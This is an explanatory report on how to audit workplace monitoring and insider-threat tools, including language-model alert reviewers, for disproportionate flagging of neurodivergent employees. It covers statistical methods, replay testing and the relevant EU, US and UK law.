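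A voluntary survey can include better questions, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a company has 1,000 neurodivergent employees and the tool has flagged 3% of them. Of those without a flag, 20% answer the survey. If flagged employees are keen to complain and 60% of them answer, the survey will show a flag rate of 8.5%. If they are afraid of drawing more attention and only 5% answer, it will show 0.8%.

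The comparison between groups may still be valid if both have the same pattern of response. For example, if 60% of flagged people and 20% of unflagged people answer in each group, true flag rates of 3% and 1% appear as 8.5% and 2.9%, and the ratio is still close to three. It is a more serious problem if the groups respond differently, for example because only the neurodivergent employees fear the consequences of answering.

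LinkedIn has tried to correct for this kind of bias in its data on race, which comes from a voluntary survey that about 6% of its US members have answered. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that a statistical correction got the direction of the bias right, but that they struggled to estimate its size. They would also have had to recalibrate the correction for every AI system they tested.

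Neurodivergent employees who keep a diagnosis private, or don't have one, would be counted in the comparison group, but this would have a fairly small effect on the result. If only 200 of the 1,000 neurodivergent employees identified themselves, and they were typical of the rest, the comparison group's flag rate would rise from 1% to about 1.2%, and the ratio would fall from 3 to 2.6. The bigger problem is that the audit would have only 200 identified neurodivergent employees to compare, instead of 1,000.

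A confidential panel could make employees less afraid to answer questions about their diagnoses and working habits. An outside body, such as a university or disability organisation, would recruit employees, record this information, and match it to the tool's flags. The employer would see only group totals. The outside body should use flags from before people joined the panel, because they might work differently once they knew someone was studying them.

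Even totals can identify people in a small company. If the report says the tool flagged one of four employees with Tourette syndrome, their colleagues may guess who it was. For the Dutch audit, Statistics Netherlands rounded its figures to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups smaller than ten. Under the same rule, an audit with a panel of 50 people might not be able to publish the number of flags. The panel would still miss anyone who doesn't trust the outside body.

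### Searching for over-flagged groups

Clustering software can look for groups that a monitoring tool flags unusually often, without data on anyone's diagnosis. The software that Holstege and colleagues used for the Dutch audit starts with everyone in one cluster. It splits the cluster where the outcome varies most into two groups of people with similar characteristics, and repeats this until the clusters reach a minimum size.

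Some cluster will always have the highest flag rate, even if only by chance, so the researchers used 80% of the records to find the clusters and the other 20% to test whether the differences were real. They also used a stricter significance threshold because they were testing several clusters. The software found three clusters in the 2014 data.

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
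|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly further from their parents, all at university | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often in vocational education and near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The software found the most affected students without using their origin. But this was a fairly easy test, because it clustered students by the same three characteristics that determined their risk scores. The high scores of vocational students who lived near their parents therefore partly followed from the scoring rule. The researchers could see the disparity by origin only after adding national statistics, and no comparable statistics link neurodivergence to login times or file downloads.

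Clustering might show that a workplace tool over-flags people who start after 6 p.m. and use uncommon software. The clusters couldn't establish that these people were neurodivergent, but the employer could ask them why they work that way, or just correct the error. Holstege and colleagues likewise describe the results as a starting point for human assessment, not proof of discrimination.

Size is a further obstacle, because the researchers considered minimum clusters of 5,000 to 30,000 students and many employers have fewer staff than that in total. *FairTree* (2026) tested methods that search for affected subgroups in smaller samples. One of its own two tests still worked well in a sample of 500 when the smaller group made up only 20%, while the other had little chance of finding a difference at any group size. A rival method, SliceLine, found differences when tuned to be more sensitive,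 but also produced many false findings. An employer should therefore first run any such method on data with no real disparity, to see how often it finds one anyway.

### Encrypted and probabilistic measurement

LinkedIn measures disparities by race without assigning a race to any member. Osoba and colleagues use US census tables and a member's surname and location to estimate the probability that the member belongs to each of six groups. The rate for a group is a weighted average, in which someone with a 70% probability of belonging to the group counts as 0.7 of a person.

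The system first changes about 5% of the survey answers at random, so no answer can be taken as certain. Two teams then divide the data so that neither sees everything, with one holding the probabilities and the other the outcomes. They encrypt the members' identifiers so they can match records without revealing whose they are. The first team calculates the weighted totals on encrypted outcomes, and the second decrypts only the totals. The teams then delete the keys and individual records.

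An employer could use the same kind of encryption with a voluntary survey. The personnel department would hold the diagnoses and the security team the flags, and neither would see the other's data. Osoba and colleagues found that testing such a two-party system cost at least ten times as much as testing an ordinary one. The employer would also need rules about how often anyone may run the audit, because comparing the totals before and after one person joins a group could reveal that person's result.

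The probabilities would be much harder to replace, because neither a surname nor an address indicates whether someone has ADHD. Software could try to guess from behaviour, but it would probably rely on the same late nights and irregular hours that cause the flags. Many employees would also object to an employer guessing their diagnosis.

Vague probabilities also hide real differences. Suppose the tool flags 3% of a company's 1,000 neurodivergent employees and 1% of its other 9,000. The employer's estimates give 2,000 people a 30% chance of being neurodivergent and the other 8,000 a 5% chance. Even if those probabilities are right, the weighted flag rates are 1.4% and 1.2%, so a threefold difference almost disappears. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method. They found no statistically significant disparity in either of the two ranking systems they tested, but that result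 is less reassuring if many members had vague estimates.

### How many people an audit needs

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people needed. With two groups of equal size, it becomes

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true flag rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one (80% power). For flag rates of 1% and 3%, the required sample is 7.85 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 765 people per group. If 2% of staff identified themselves as neurodivergent, an employer would need about 38,000 employees to reach that number.

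| Flag rates | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,315 |
| 1% and 3% | 765 |
| 1% and 5% | 282 |
| 1% and 10% | 97 |

The comparison group is usually much larger than the neurodivergent group, which makes a difference in flag rates easier to detect. The next table assumes the employer knows that the flag rate for everyone else is 1%. It shows the lowest flag rate among neurodivergent employees that the employer would have an 80% chance of detecting. The table uses exact probabilities because the formula becomes unreliable with so few flags.

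| Neurodivergent employees in the audit | Lowest detectable flag rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 8.4% |
| 100 | 5.5% |
| 200 | 3.9% |
| 400 | 2.8% |
| 2,000 | 1.7% |

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls this limit the resolution of an audit, and the range below it a "no-power zone". An employer with 50 neurodivergent staff would usually miss a threefold difference in flag rates, because it would expect 1.5 flagged people instead of 0.5.

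In a small group, failing to find a difference is therefore not evidence that the tool is fair. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, propose certifying a system as fair if the range of plausible differences includes zero. With 50 people, that rule would certify many unfair tools. For internal audits, it is better to assume the tool is unfair until the data show otherwise, as Singh and colleagues suggest. The employer would first decide how large a gap it could tolerate, then require the whole plausible range to lie below that limit.

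Small audits can still be useful if they report that range, because it shows how uncertain the result is. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) recommends a standard test for large groups and a Bayesian test for small ones. The Bayesian test calculates how plausible each possible rate is, given the data. If the tool flagged three of 50 people, and the auditor started by treating every rate as equally likely, the plausible range would be about 2% to 16%.

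### Combining months and employers

An employer can collect more data by waiting, but how much this helps depends on whether the tool keeps flagging the same people. Suppose it flags 1% of typical employees and 3% of neurodivergent employees each month. If each month's flags fall at random within each group, after a year the tool will have flagged 11% of the first group and 31% of the second at least once, and the employer needs only about 67 people per group to detect the difference. If the tool flags the same people every month, the yearly rates are still 1% and 3%, and the employer still needs 765 per group.

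An auditor who treats one person's 12 monthly records as independent, as if they came from 12 people, will be far too confident, especially when the flags are concentrated on a few employees. One remedy is to count each person once. Another is to estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly sampling people at random, keeping each person's full record, instead of sampling separate months.

Combining data from employers that use the same product would add more people to the audit. The vendor is best placed to do this, as it may have hundreds of customers. The auditor should compare the groups within each company before combining the results, since one customer may have chosen a much lower threshold than another. If that customer also employs more neurodivergent people, adding up everyone's flags would create a disparity even if every company treated its own staff equally. The same problem can arise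 within one employer if the vendor updates the software halfway through the year.

### Testing many groups

An auditor who compares 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one false disparity, if the tests are independent and the tool is fair. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. Each test then uses a 0.25% level, and distinguishing a 1% rate from a 3% rate takes about 1,460 people per group instead of 765.

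The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. On average, it keeps the share of false findings among the reported groups to 5% or less. It ranks the results from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance. With 20 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, the next with 0.75% and so on. It finds the largest p-value that is no higher than its threshold, then reports that group and all those ranked before it. If the four smallest p-values were 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.6% and 3%, and the rest were larger than 5%, it would report three groups, while Bonferroni would report one.

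*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) argues that this looser kind of guarantee suits a search for affected groups, because wrongly reporting a disparity does less harm than wrongly certifying a system as fair. That seems right for a first audit, where the next step is only to look more closely.

The same paper illustrates its method on COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending in US courts, by looking for groups whose false-positive rate exceeds the average by more than five percentage points. That margin would be far too large for workplace monitoring. If the average were 1%, the tool could wrongly flag a group at nearly six times that rate without the audit reporting it. An employer should set a margin suited to its own flag rates and keep the list of groups short, since testing fewer groups requires a less severe statistical correction.

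### Replay testing

In a replay test, an auditor runs prepared records through a copy of the tool and sees which ones it flags. The test doesn't require a large group of people or their diagnoses. The auditor can also change one habit at a time in the records to find out what caused a difference in flagging.

The auditor starts with the records of an innocent employee with ordinary habits, either simulated or taken from real logs with identifying details removed. They make copies, each with one change. One copy has the same average activity but a wider spread. Another moves the working day to the evening, a third keeps only the last five days of history, and a fourth has the employee start work later from the halfway point on. The auditor runs hundreds of these sets through the tool and compares how often it flags the copies with how often it flags the originals.

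The auditor can compare the tool's false-positive rates with the earlier calculations. Under a 3-sigma rule, a spread 14.3% above the pooled value should raise the daily rate from 0.27% to 0.87%, and having only five days of history should raise it to 5.2%. If the tool flags the evening worker far more often than the original, the auditor can rerun the records with peer comparison switched off. If the difference disappears, peer comparison caused it.

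The auditor should also insert the same theft into every copy. Otherwise, a tool that never flagged anyone would pass. The auditor can then also measure how many more thefts a fairer setting would miss, which the employer can't learn from real cases because it has too few.

Software for such tests already exists. Flynt's simulator, the source of the insider-threat benchmark described earlier, is open source and produces logs in formats that Splunk, Microsoft Sentinel and other security products can read. An auditor could adapt it to include innocent employees who work unusual hours from the first day, a case missing from the original benchmark.

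*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) shows that replay also works with language-model reviewers. The researchers fed four days of recorded activity through a working security system, which raised alerts as it would in normal use. The models then had to search the logs and decide whether to dismiss each of 1,247 alerts, without seeing the correct answers. Five common ways of organising the model's reasoning missed 40% to 70% of the attack alerts. The researchers' own design, in which separate agents propose, challenge and judge each decision, missed 3% and wrongly escalated about a dozen of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

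Those harmless alerts were mostly routine events such as successful email logins, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would treat an unusual employee. But the models often dismissed an alert because a search had found nothing. A reviewer that dismisses alerts too readily can appear to treat everyone fairly, so a fairness test also needs to include real attacks.

An auditor can use replay records, like other simulated data, to test how the tool responds to a wide spread, but not to find out how many neurodivergent people have one. Suppose the tool flags 3% of people with a wide spread and 1% of everyone else. If 40% of neurodivergent employees and 20% of others had a wide spread, and nothing else affected who was flagged, the overall flag rates would be 1.8% and 1.4%. The employer would need a survey or panel to find out whether the 40% and 20% were realistic. Neurodivergent employees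 could also help design the records, since they may know of habits the auditor wouldn't think of.

### A test for a language-model reviewer

A language-model reviewer needs its own test because it responds to explanations as well as numbers. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) publishes the instructions for one such reviewer. The model receives the alert, up to 25 recent events, and the person's role, team, usual working hours and on-call status. The instructions include a warning that legitimate activity often looks suspicious, with examples such as travel, backups and engineers handling emergencies. They don't mention new employees, assistive software or agreed changes of hours. If the model labels an alert benign with a confidence of at least 0.7, the system closes it, although a stricter version requires 0.9.

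The "usual working hours" entry could determine the outcome of many cases. Someone may have worked evenings for three years while their personnel record still lists nine to five. With only 25 events, the model might not detect that the habit is old.

An auditor could test this reviewer with 400 alerts about innocent activity, each describing a 10 p.m. login followed by ordinary work. The model would review six versions of each alert.

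| Version | Change to the record | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Usual hours are nine to five | The starting point |
| Evening worker | Usual hours are 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. | Whether the model accepts an unusual routine |
| Newcomer | The account is ten days old, with no usual hours | Whether it treats newness as suspicious |
| Agreed change | A manager's note agrees to later hours | Whether it accepts a practical explanation |
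| Knee operation | The note also gives this as the reason | Whether any medical detail affects the verdict |
| Autism | The note gives autism as the reason instead | Whether this diagnosis affects the verdict |

The most important comparison for bias is between the last two versions, which differ only in the medical reason. Another pair could keep the facts the same but make the employee's messages blunter.

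This follows the paired designs that researchers use to test language models for bias, as in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026). Kamruzzaman and Kim also showed their profiles in random order, in case the order affected the model's choice. Wohn and colleagues first confirmed that their scenarios could bring out the stereotype they were studying. An auditor could similarly include a note that ought to change the verdict, such as one from the manager saying that nobody had approved the login. If the note makes no difference, the test is too insensitive to find bias.

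The auditor should run each version several times and take the most common result, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The auditor should also record whether the system closes the alert, not just the model's verdict, because a fall in confidence from 0.72 to 0.68 would leave an innocent person's case open.

Suppose the system closes 18 of the 400 alerts with the knee-operation note but not with the autism note, and does the reverse for six. If the diagnosis made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the result would be fairly good evidence of bias. Pairing lets the auditor detect a difference of three percentage points with 400 alerts, because nothing else varies between the versions.

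The auditor should then add 100 alerts that involve real theft, each in the same six versions, to check that the model doesn't accept every note as true. They should also run the complete system from raw logs to final verdict. If the anomaly detector flags evening workers three times as often as others and the reviewer clears 90% of the innocent people in both groups, evening workers will still be three times as likely to face an investigation.

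The results apply only to the model and instructions tested. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) found that different models gave substantially different results with identical prompts. An employer should therefore repeat the test when the vendor changes the model, even if nothing else in the product changes.

### Retesting after a change

Once the auditor has found a likely cause, the employer can change that part of the tool and run the same records through it again. The employer should also run records that the vendor hasn't seen, since the vendor could otherwise adjust the product to pass the known test.

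A fix for one group can harm another, especially if the tool has to fill a daily quota of flags. A fix can also lower the average error but make errors fall more persistently on the same people, as *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication* found when some features were added to a recognition system. The retest should therefore cover every group in the original audit and measure how many people are flagged repeatedly and what share of planted thefts the tool catches.

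The employer should then compare real flags from several months before and after the change, because replay can show that the tool now treats the test records equally, but not whether the people it used to over-flag are better off.

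## Who can require an audit

An employer can audit its own monitoring tool at any time, but no law in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom appears to require it to measure how often the tool wrongly flags neurodivergent staff. Some regulators can inspect a tool or order tests. Flagged people mostly have to complain or sue, which is difficult if nobody has told them about the flag.

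### How the EU's AI Act classes monitoring

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, classes some uses as high-risk. Companies may still sell and use systems for these purposes, but they must control risks such as bias and allow human oversight.

| Use | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour or performance | High-risk |
| Detecting prohibited behaviour in exams at schools and universities | High-risk |
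| Helping authorities to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits | High-risk |
| Detecting financial fraud | Excluded from the high-risk entry on credit scoring |
| Inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in education | Banned since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons |

Card-fraud software usually falls outside the high-risk rules, even though it too can flag people for harmless changes in behaviour. The ban on inferring emotions covers faces, voices and typing rhythm, but not the wording of messages, so an employer could still search emails for signs of disengagement.

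It is less clear whether insider-threat software counts as worker monitoring. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the answer depends on the vendor's intended purpose, so a vendor might describe its product as protection against stolen passwords. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also lists some workplace systems used solely for safety as outside the high-risk class. But software that scores employees' behaviour fits the Act's wording closely, and "safety" does not obviously include preventing data theft.

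Under the draft, a vendor also can't avoid the high-risk class just by adding a human reviewer. The draft counts an anomaly detector and a language model as one system if together they materially influence a decision about someone. The Act exempts some minor tasks, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that monitoring tools that rely on behavioural scoring don't qualify, because such scoring is a form of profiling.

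The Act does not apply to systems used only for national security, defence or military purposes, so it does not protect staff whom an intelligence agency monitors for those reasons.

### The delay to December 2027

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for worker monitoring, proctoring and the other listed uses, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

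A vendor that lawfully sells at least one unit before that date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An employer could therefore install a monitoring tool in 2028 that has never had to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Once the duties apply, employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on such a system significantly harms them. The July regulation postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so this right probably has little force before December 2027, even though the regulation did not postpone it directly. The right also applies only when there is a decision, so an employee may have nothing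 to challenge if an analyst reads their messages because of a flag and then closes the case.

### Who can order tests in the EU

Vendors of workplace monitoring tools will mostly check their own compliance, because biometric systems are currently the only listed uses that may need an outside certifier.

A flagged employee can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but can't order an independent test. National equality bodies, which supervise or enforce discrimination law, offer a better route to one. They can obtain documents about a high-risk system through the authority. If the documents don't show whether the system breaks discrimination law, an equality body can ask the authority to organise technical tests.

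The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers when the same company or group makes both an AI system and the general-purpose model it is built on. It can demand access to the system and appoint independent auditors. If a vendor sold a staff-monitoring tool based on its own language model, the AI Office could usually send outside experts to examine it. Customers using the tool would remain under national supervision.

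### Data-protection rules on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to workplace monitoring. It generally prohibits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract, but the person affected can then ask for human review and contest the result. Automatic suspension from work might qualify as such a decision, but a flag that an analyst properly reviews usually would not.

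The analyst's involvement has to be real, however. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning may apply to an employer whose analysts almost always follow the software's score, though the court has not ruled on this.

People can request a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, which could reveal a flag they didn't know about. But national laws can restrict this right where disclosure would obstruct the detection of crime. A data-protection authority faces fewer obstacles, because it can start an audit without a complaint and demand access to personal data and equipment.

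### Disability law in the United States

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires employers with at least 15 staff to make reasonable accommodations for limitations they know about, unless this would cause undue hardship. For example, an employer could adjust the baseline for an employee who works irregular hours. The ADA also prohibits selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the criteria are job-related and necessary for the business. An employee dismissed because of a flag could argue that the threshold that triggered it was such a criterion, but someone who was only investigated would have a harder case.

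Before they can sue, employees must usually file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission within 180 or 300 days, depending on the state. The commission can demand records, but a 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on a rule's unequal effects. Employees can still bring such cases themselves.

In a New Jersey lawsuit, Glennis Von Sander-Timinski alleges that Sutherland Healthcare Solutions fired her from a remote job after she objected to AI software that photographed her through her webcam. According to Tech Times' *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026), she alleges that the software took about 160 pictures per eight-hour shift and that her doctor cited anxiety and lupus flare-ups. She knew about the camera, so she could object before any flag was raised. An employee whose company scores their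 logins in the background may not get that chance.

*Meta Faces Landmark Lawsuit Alleging AI Tools Targeted Disabled Workers for Layoffs* (Curl, 2026) reports a claim from another lawsuit that Meta's AI tools gave lower scores to employees on protected leave because they had less recent activity to measure. If the claim is true, the cause resembles the thin-history problem, although the scores related to layoffs, not security.

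### California's new laws

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI at work. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), one of them, AB 1883, restricts AI surveillance that infers emotions. Another, SB 947, covers discipline and dismissal and takes effect on 1 July 2027.

Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not discipline or dismiss someone solely on the output of an automated system. If the employer relies primarily on that output, a person must corroborate it with other evidence or the underlying data. The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it used the system and, on request, describe the employee's data that the system used. This removes part of the secrecy problem, because the employee learns that software was involved without having to suspect it first.

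The law has several gaps for people flagged by security software:

- It covers discipline and dismissal, not flags or investigations that end without either.
- Its definition excludes firewalls and "identity and access management tools", so vendors may argue that software for detecting suspicious logins is exempt.
- It exempts systems that an employer reasonably needs to meet certain federal requirements on defence and national security work, which could cover many contractors' insider-threat programmes.
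- Employees can't sue under it. An earlier version let them, but the final one leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

SB 947 doesn't require a bias audit either, but California's civil-rights regulations give employers more reason to carry one out. Since October 2025, those regulations have made anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in discrimination cases involving automated systems.

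Few US rules deal specifically with how employers monitor staff, although disability law already applies. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center therefore overstated the gap when she told Merchant that there are "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring (*California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, 2026).

### Equality law and monitoring guidance in the UK

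Under the Equality Act 2010, a rule that applies to everyone can be indirect discrimination if it puts people with a particular disability at a disadvantage. The employer has a defence if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as preventing data theft. The disadvantage must affect people with the same disability as the claimant, so an audit that reported only on "neurodivergent" staff might be too broad to support an autistic employee's claim.

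In Essop v Home Office (2017), the Supreme Court held that claimants don't have to prove why their group is at a disadvantage. Ethnic-minority and older civil servants had passed a promotion test less often than others, and nobody knew why. An audit that found a clear disparity but not its cause could therefore still be useful evidence.

Employers must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled staff, but only if they know, or could reasonably be expected to know, about the disability and the likely disadvantage. *Remote worker with anxiety wins discrimination case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Croydon tribunal found Holiday Extras had discriminated against a remote worker with anxiety, ADHD and autism by not letting her switch off her camera. The case is relevant to webcam monitoring, but it concerned a visible camera, and decisions at this level do not bind other tribunals.

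The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data-protection regulator, can compel an organisation to undergo a data-protection audit. In its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, which is not itself law, the ICO tells employers to assess high-risk monitoring before starting it, choose the least intrusive method and normally tell workers what they are monitoring and why. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can also investigate an employer it suspects of unlawful discrimination.

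### Legal limits on collecting disability data

An auditor who wants to compare autistic staff with their colleagues needs health data, which all three jurisdictions restrict.

In the EU, the July 2026 regulation lets employers that use AI systems process data such as diagnoses in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, but does not require them to look for bias. The employer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It should therefore start with ordinary personnel records and replay tests. Neither can measure how often the tool flags autistic staff in practice, so an employer that still needs this figure would have a stronger case for collecting diagnoses.

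The employer must also deny other parties access to the data and delete it after correcting the bias. The new rule therefore makes it hard to give diagnoses to an outside panel, although the panel might collect them itself with people's explicit consent. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data-protection bodies had asked lawmakers to limit such processing to what is strictly necessary.

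In the US, the ADA prohibits employers from asking staff whether they have a disability unless the question is job-related and necessary for the business. A compulsory survey would probably break this rule, but a voluntary, confidential panel run by an outside body would carry less risk. From July 2027, SB 947 will also bar employers in California from using automated decision systems to infer whether someone is disabled.

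UK law is more favourable to this kind of audit. Employers may process health data to monitor equality of treatment, subject to safeguards. They can't use the data to make decisions about the person it describes, and must stop processing it if that person objects in writing.

### Knowing about the flag and disclosing a condition

The table shows why an innocent person may be unable to use these rights soon after a flag.

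| Right | Does the person need to know about the flag? | Do they need to disclose a condition? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR access to data | No, but the employer may be allowed to withhold it | No |
| AI Act explanation | They need to know about a harmful decision | No |
| ADA accommodation | Usually, if they want the tool adjusted | Usually |
| SB 947 notice | No, the employer must tell them after relevant discipline or dismissal | No |
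| UK reasonable adjustments | Usually, if they want the tool adjusted | Usually, unless the employer should already know |
| UK indirect discrimination claim | Yes, in practice | Yes, to bring the claim |

The rights that employees can use without disclosing a disability mainly provide information. To have the tool adjusted because of a disability, an employee usually has to reveal the condition to the organisation that is monitoring them. Some people have no diagnosis to disclose, and although these laws don't always require one, proving a disability without medical evidence is difficult.

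### Secrecy and confidential audits

Employers have good reasons to keep some details secret. Suppose an employee opens 200 files on a normal day and the software flags any day above 500. An employee who knew the threshold could steal 300 extra files a day, or 6,000 in 20 working days, without being flagged. Telling a suspect about an investigation could also give them time to destroy evidence.

These reasons don't justify keeping everything secret. Microsoft already publishes the length of Sentinel's baseline windows, and a thief would learn little from the false-positive rate for newcomers. An outside auditor could examine the sensitive details in confidence. The information could be divided as follows.

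| Information | Share with staff? | Share with the auditor? |
|---|---|---|
| Types of data and comparison used | Yes | Yes |
| Exact thresholds and weights | No | Yes |
| False-positive rates by group | Yes, if the groups are large enough | Yes |
| Share of planted thefts caught in each group | No | Yes |
| A person's own flags | After the case closes | Only if the audit needs them |

Courts already handle some secrets in a similar way. In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company can't refuse to explain an automated decision just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. US courts can restrict sensitive evidence to the lawyers and experts in a case.

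In Tariq v Home Office (2011), a UK national-security case, an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance claimed race and religious discrimination. The Supreme Court allowed the tribunal to hear secret evidence in his absence, with a security-cleared lawyer representing his interests. This let the case proceed, but someone who can't see the evidence may be unable to offer an innocent explanation for it.

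A confidential audit can show that a tool treats groups fairly, but this doesn't show that a particular flag was fair. An auditor whom the vendor chooses and pays may also be reluctant to criticise the product. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and requiring the vendor to publish the group results.

Employers could also tell employees about flags once a case has closed, when there is no longer an investigation to protect. They could explain that the flag concerned login times, for example, without giving the threshold. The employee could then correct the record or ask for an adjustment before being flagged again.
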